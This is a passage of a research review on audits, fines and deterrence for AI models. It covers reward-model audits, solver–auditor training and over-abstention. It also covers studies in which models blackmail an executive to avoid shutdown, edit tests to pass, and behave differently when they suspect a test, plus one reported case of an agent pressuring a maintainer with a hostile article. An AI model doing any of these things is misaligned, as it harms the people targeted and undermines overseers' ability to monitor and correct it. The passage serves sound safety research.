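### Random and targeted audits

Wang and colleagues also tested an audit rule that a model could learn to avoid. The rule audited an answer whenever the proxy reward exceeded the score from a second small reward model by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to audit 5 per cent of answers at the start. As the trained model changed, the gap between the two scores exceeded the threshold more often, and the rule audited 8.2 per cent of answers.

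Targeted audits had a win rate 0.023 higher than random audits at p = 0.05, but the confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.053. The gains per thousand audits were nearly equal, at 0.0028 for random audits and 0.0026 for targeted audits. Wang and colleagues concluded that random audits were as efficient and had the advantage that their cost stays stable.

This comparison favours random audits because the targeted rule used more audits, and each additional audit brings a smaller gain. The results at 5 and 20 per cent suggest that randomly auditing 8.2 per cent of answers, the same share as the targeted rule, would have given a win rate of about 0.71, compared with 0.731 for the targeted rule. Randomly auditing 20 per cent of answers took 2.4 times as many audits as the targeted rule and still did slightly worse. With three models per policy, neither method is clearly better.

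If models learned to avoid the targeted rule, their answers should bunch just below its threshold. There were 3.7 per cent more answers in that range than a smooth curve predicted, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.5 per cent. Under random audits, which have no threshold, the same calculation gave an excess of 0.1 per cent. The difference was 3.6 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 7.6, which includes zero, so chance could explain it. Any evasion was also minor, because the share of answers above the threshold rose during training.

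### A solver and an auditor that train together

Those experiments fixed the audit probability or the audit rule in advance. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained the auditor along with the model it checked. One language model, the solver, received a programming problem and either wrote code or abstained. Another, the auditor, read the code and either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or abstained. The researchers ran the code against correct tests to see which model was right.

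Their theoretical model is the inspection game, with the solver as the agent and the auditor as the inspector. A violation is, for example, a plausible but wrong answer, and the fine is a loss of reward. Agarwal and colleagues add a cost w for auditing a good answer, which changes the equilibrium violation rate from k/r, the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, to

(k + w)/(r + w).

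With the earlier values, k = 20 and r = 80, setting w to 20 raises the violation rate from 25 to 40 per cent. The fine still affects only the audit rate, so the penalty paradox still applies, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

The developer wants a reliable solver and a mostly idle auditor, but this is not an equilibrium because an idle auditor gives the solver an incentive to guess. The mixed equilibrium isn't a safe target either, since models that learn from each other may cycle around it. Agarwal and colleagues proposed changing the rewards during training. Both models adjust gradually, so new rewards can steer them back toward the behavior the developer wants before either has fully adapted to the old ones.

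A program called a controller chose from eight sets of rewards. Some rewarded abstaining more, while others punished exposed errors more harshly or rewarded the auditor more for catching them. In each of 80 training rounds, the controller chose one set, the solver trained against a fixed auditor, and the auditor then trained against the fixed solver. The controller scored the pair on separate problems, giving 1 for a correct answer that the auditor accepted, 0.5 for a wrong answer it caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an undetected error. The controller then favoured sets that had recently led to high scores, but kept trying the others.

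On problems kept out of training, wrong answers fell from 0.619 to 0.286 of all responses. The other methods hardly improved:

| Training | Wrong answers at the end |
|---|---|
| Rewards chosen by the controller | 0.286 |
| One fixed set of detailed rewards | 0.598 |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Solver trained alone | 0.622 |

The detailed fixed rewards failed because the auditor abstained almost all the time, reaching 99.7 per cent halfway through training. The solver earned 1 for a correct answer, lost 1 for an error that the auditor caught, and earned 0.1 for either an uncaught error or an abstention. If the auditor catches half of all errors, the solver should answer only when it has at least a 38 per cent chance of being right. If the auditor catches none, the solver should always guess, because a guess never earns less than abstaining.

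Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's silence to the solver's improvement, which left fewer errors to find. This may be true of the training problems, but about 60 per cent of responses to the separate problems were still wrong. The auditor also lost 2 for an invalid test, twice what it earned for exposing a bug, which may have been enough to deter it from submitting tests.

### More abstention or better answers

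Most of the drop in the solver's rate of wrong answers came from declining to answer, rather than from better programming. When Agarwal and colleagues prevented the final solver from abstaining, it got 58 per cent of all problems wrong, compared with 62 per cent at the start. The figures imply that it normally declined about a third of the problems.

The model declined sensibly, since it was wrong 86 per cent of the time when forced to answer problems it would otherwise have declined. This compliance is useful if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but the audits didn't necessarily cause it. One of the eight sets of rewards gave 0.55 for abstaining, which makes it worthwhile to decline any problem with less than an even chance of success, even without an audit.

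Rewarding a solver for abstaining can also make it abstain far too often. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining did so 97.5 per cent of the time and got only 1 per cent of the problems wrong. Answering would have earned a higher expected reward on any problem it had more than a one-in-ten chance of solving. This looks like the hot-stove effect, because a solver that no longer answers can't learn which problems it could solve.

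On 400 problems from another collection, LiveCodeBench, the controller's solver got 56.75 per cent wrong, compared with 84 per cent for the solver trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But it also solved fewer problems, and it scored lower than the untrained model on the controller's own scale. When the researchers prevented it from abstaining, it failed 85 per cent of the problems, about as many as the untrained model. It had learned when to decline new problems, but apparently not how to write better code for them.

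Agarwal and colleagues trained each method only once, so luck may account for some of the difference. It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered, because the controller used each of the eight sets 8 to 11 times in 80 rounds and its final estimates of their value were almost equal. A run with sets chosen at random would show whether repeatedly changing the rewards is enough.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest keeping an auditor honest without changing its rewards. A more reliable judge would check every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, and the auditor would lose reward for any error the judge found in the unflagged answers. Suppose the judge checks 10 per cent of unflagged answers and recognises every error. Each error then has at least a 10 per cent chance of exposure even if the auditor does nothing, and a fine of 1,000 deters a violation worth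 100. The developer must commit to paying for the judge, but the scheme no longer relies on the auditor finding enough errors to make its work worthwhile.

### Audit probabilities stated in a prompt

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 workshop study, tested whether a stated audit probability deters three language models without further training. It used a scenario by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which a model handles a company's email. The emails show that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair, so the model could blackmail him to stay in operation. The prompt stated an audit probability of 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95 per cent.

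Blackmail rates fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across the three models as the stated probability of an audit rose. The models also discussed the probability more in their written reasoning. This suggests that they responded to the number as well as to the mention of an audit. But the models may have taken a stated zero chance of an audit as permission, in which case part of the fall comes from removing that permission.

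The models also responded differently when the prompt called the scenario a behavioural evaluation. With this label, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed about as often as without it, DeepSeek R1 blackmailed somewhat less often, and Claude Sonnet 4's blackmail rate fell to its level under a high audit probability. A warning about audits may therefore affect Sonnet 4 mainly by suggesting that it is being tested. That explanation is much less convincing for Opus 4, which responded to the audit probability but not to the label.

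Self-interest alone doesn't explain the results very well. A model that cares only about staying in operation has little to lose, because it faces shutdown even if it behaves. If an audit only stops the blackmail, the model still does better with a 5 per cent chance of success than with none, so even a 95 per cent audit probability shouldn't deter it. The models must have expected a further penalty, cared about something besides survival, or taken the warning as guidance on how they ought to behave.

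The study also named consequences for others, such as layoffs among engineers or the deactivation of other copies of the model. The models acknowledged these, but blackmail rates didn't change consistently. A purely self-interested agent would ignore harm to others, so this result doesn't show that the models would ignore a penalty on themselves.

### Weighing the risk or following the wording

Newer models may need less deterrence. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, reports on 22 models in the blackmail scenario, which were told either that a compliance team would review their actions or that nobody would. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed under either condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't either, but it identified the scenario as a test in its reasoning, so its behaviour there may not predict its behaviour in real work. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which an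 AI agent published a hostile article about a software maintainer to pressure him into accepting its code.

Among the older models, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91 per cent of runs with no notice, 71 per cent when told there would be a review and 95 per cent when told there would be none. A plain instruction not to endanger human safety reduced its rate to 9 per cent. The notices had little effect on DeepSeek V3.2, which had rates of 94 and 98 per cent. According to the post, a model may interpret a notice about monitoring as an implied instruction to behave safely.

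A model might also respond to punishment the way people do in the texts it learned from. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a language model simulated citizens of several countries, and the simulated crime rates fell as the described punishments became more severe. The model itself had nothing at stake, so a model that responds more strongly to a greater stated risk isn't necessarily protecting its own interests.

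Giving both the gain from breaking a rule and the fine in the prompt makes it easier to tell whether a model is calculating or responding to wording. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve language models to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental rule required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and an uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. Some prompts described an audit as unlikely and the fine as $2,400, so breaking the rule was clearly profitable. Others described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200, so it was profitable only if the chance of an audit was below a third.

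The researchers also varied the wording of the rule. The table shows compliance rates for five of the models and for an agent that only compares the saving with the expected fine.

| Model | Rule required, no fine mentioned | Rule required, small fine | Rule "not mandatory", large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% | 100% |
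| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |
| Calculating agent | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Stating a small fine reduced compliance in seven of the twelve models and left it at 100 per cent in the other five. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the day-care experiment, since stating a small fine for breaking the rule seems to prompt a calculation that a plain requirement doesn't. Yet Gemini 3 Flash, which responded most strongly to the small fine, complied even less when the fine was large and the wording permissive. A model weighing only money would have complied more. The permissive wording also makes it unclear what the fine is for, so some models may have concluded that no rule applied.

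The company pays the fine in these prompts, so a model can weigh it on a user's behalf without being deterred itself. Comparing prompts with the same expected fine would better test how models weigh risk. The prompts could keep the same requirement and state either a 10 per cent chance of a $20,000 fine or a 50 per cent chance of a $4,000 fine. A model that responds to the mention of frequent audits would comply more when the chance is 50 per cent.

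Models sometimes break a rule because their instructions conflict. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gave language models small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. The models could pass every test only by cheating, either editing the tests or writing code to satisfy the faulty one. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of attempts, while two Claude models never did. A notice that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, the seven models did not cheat in any of 280 attempts.
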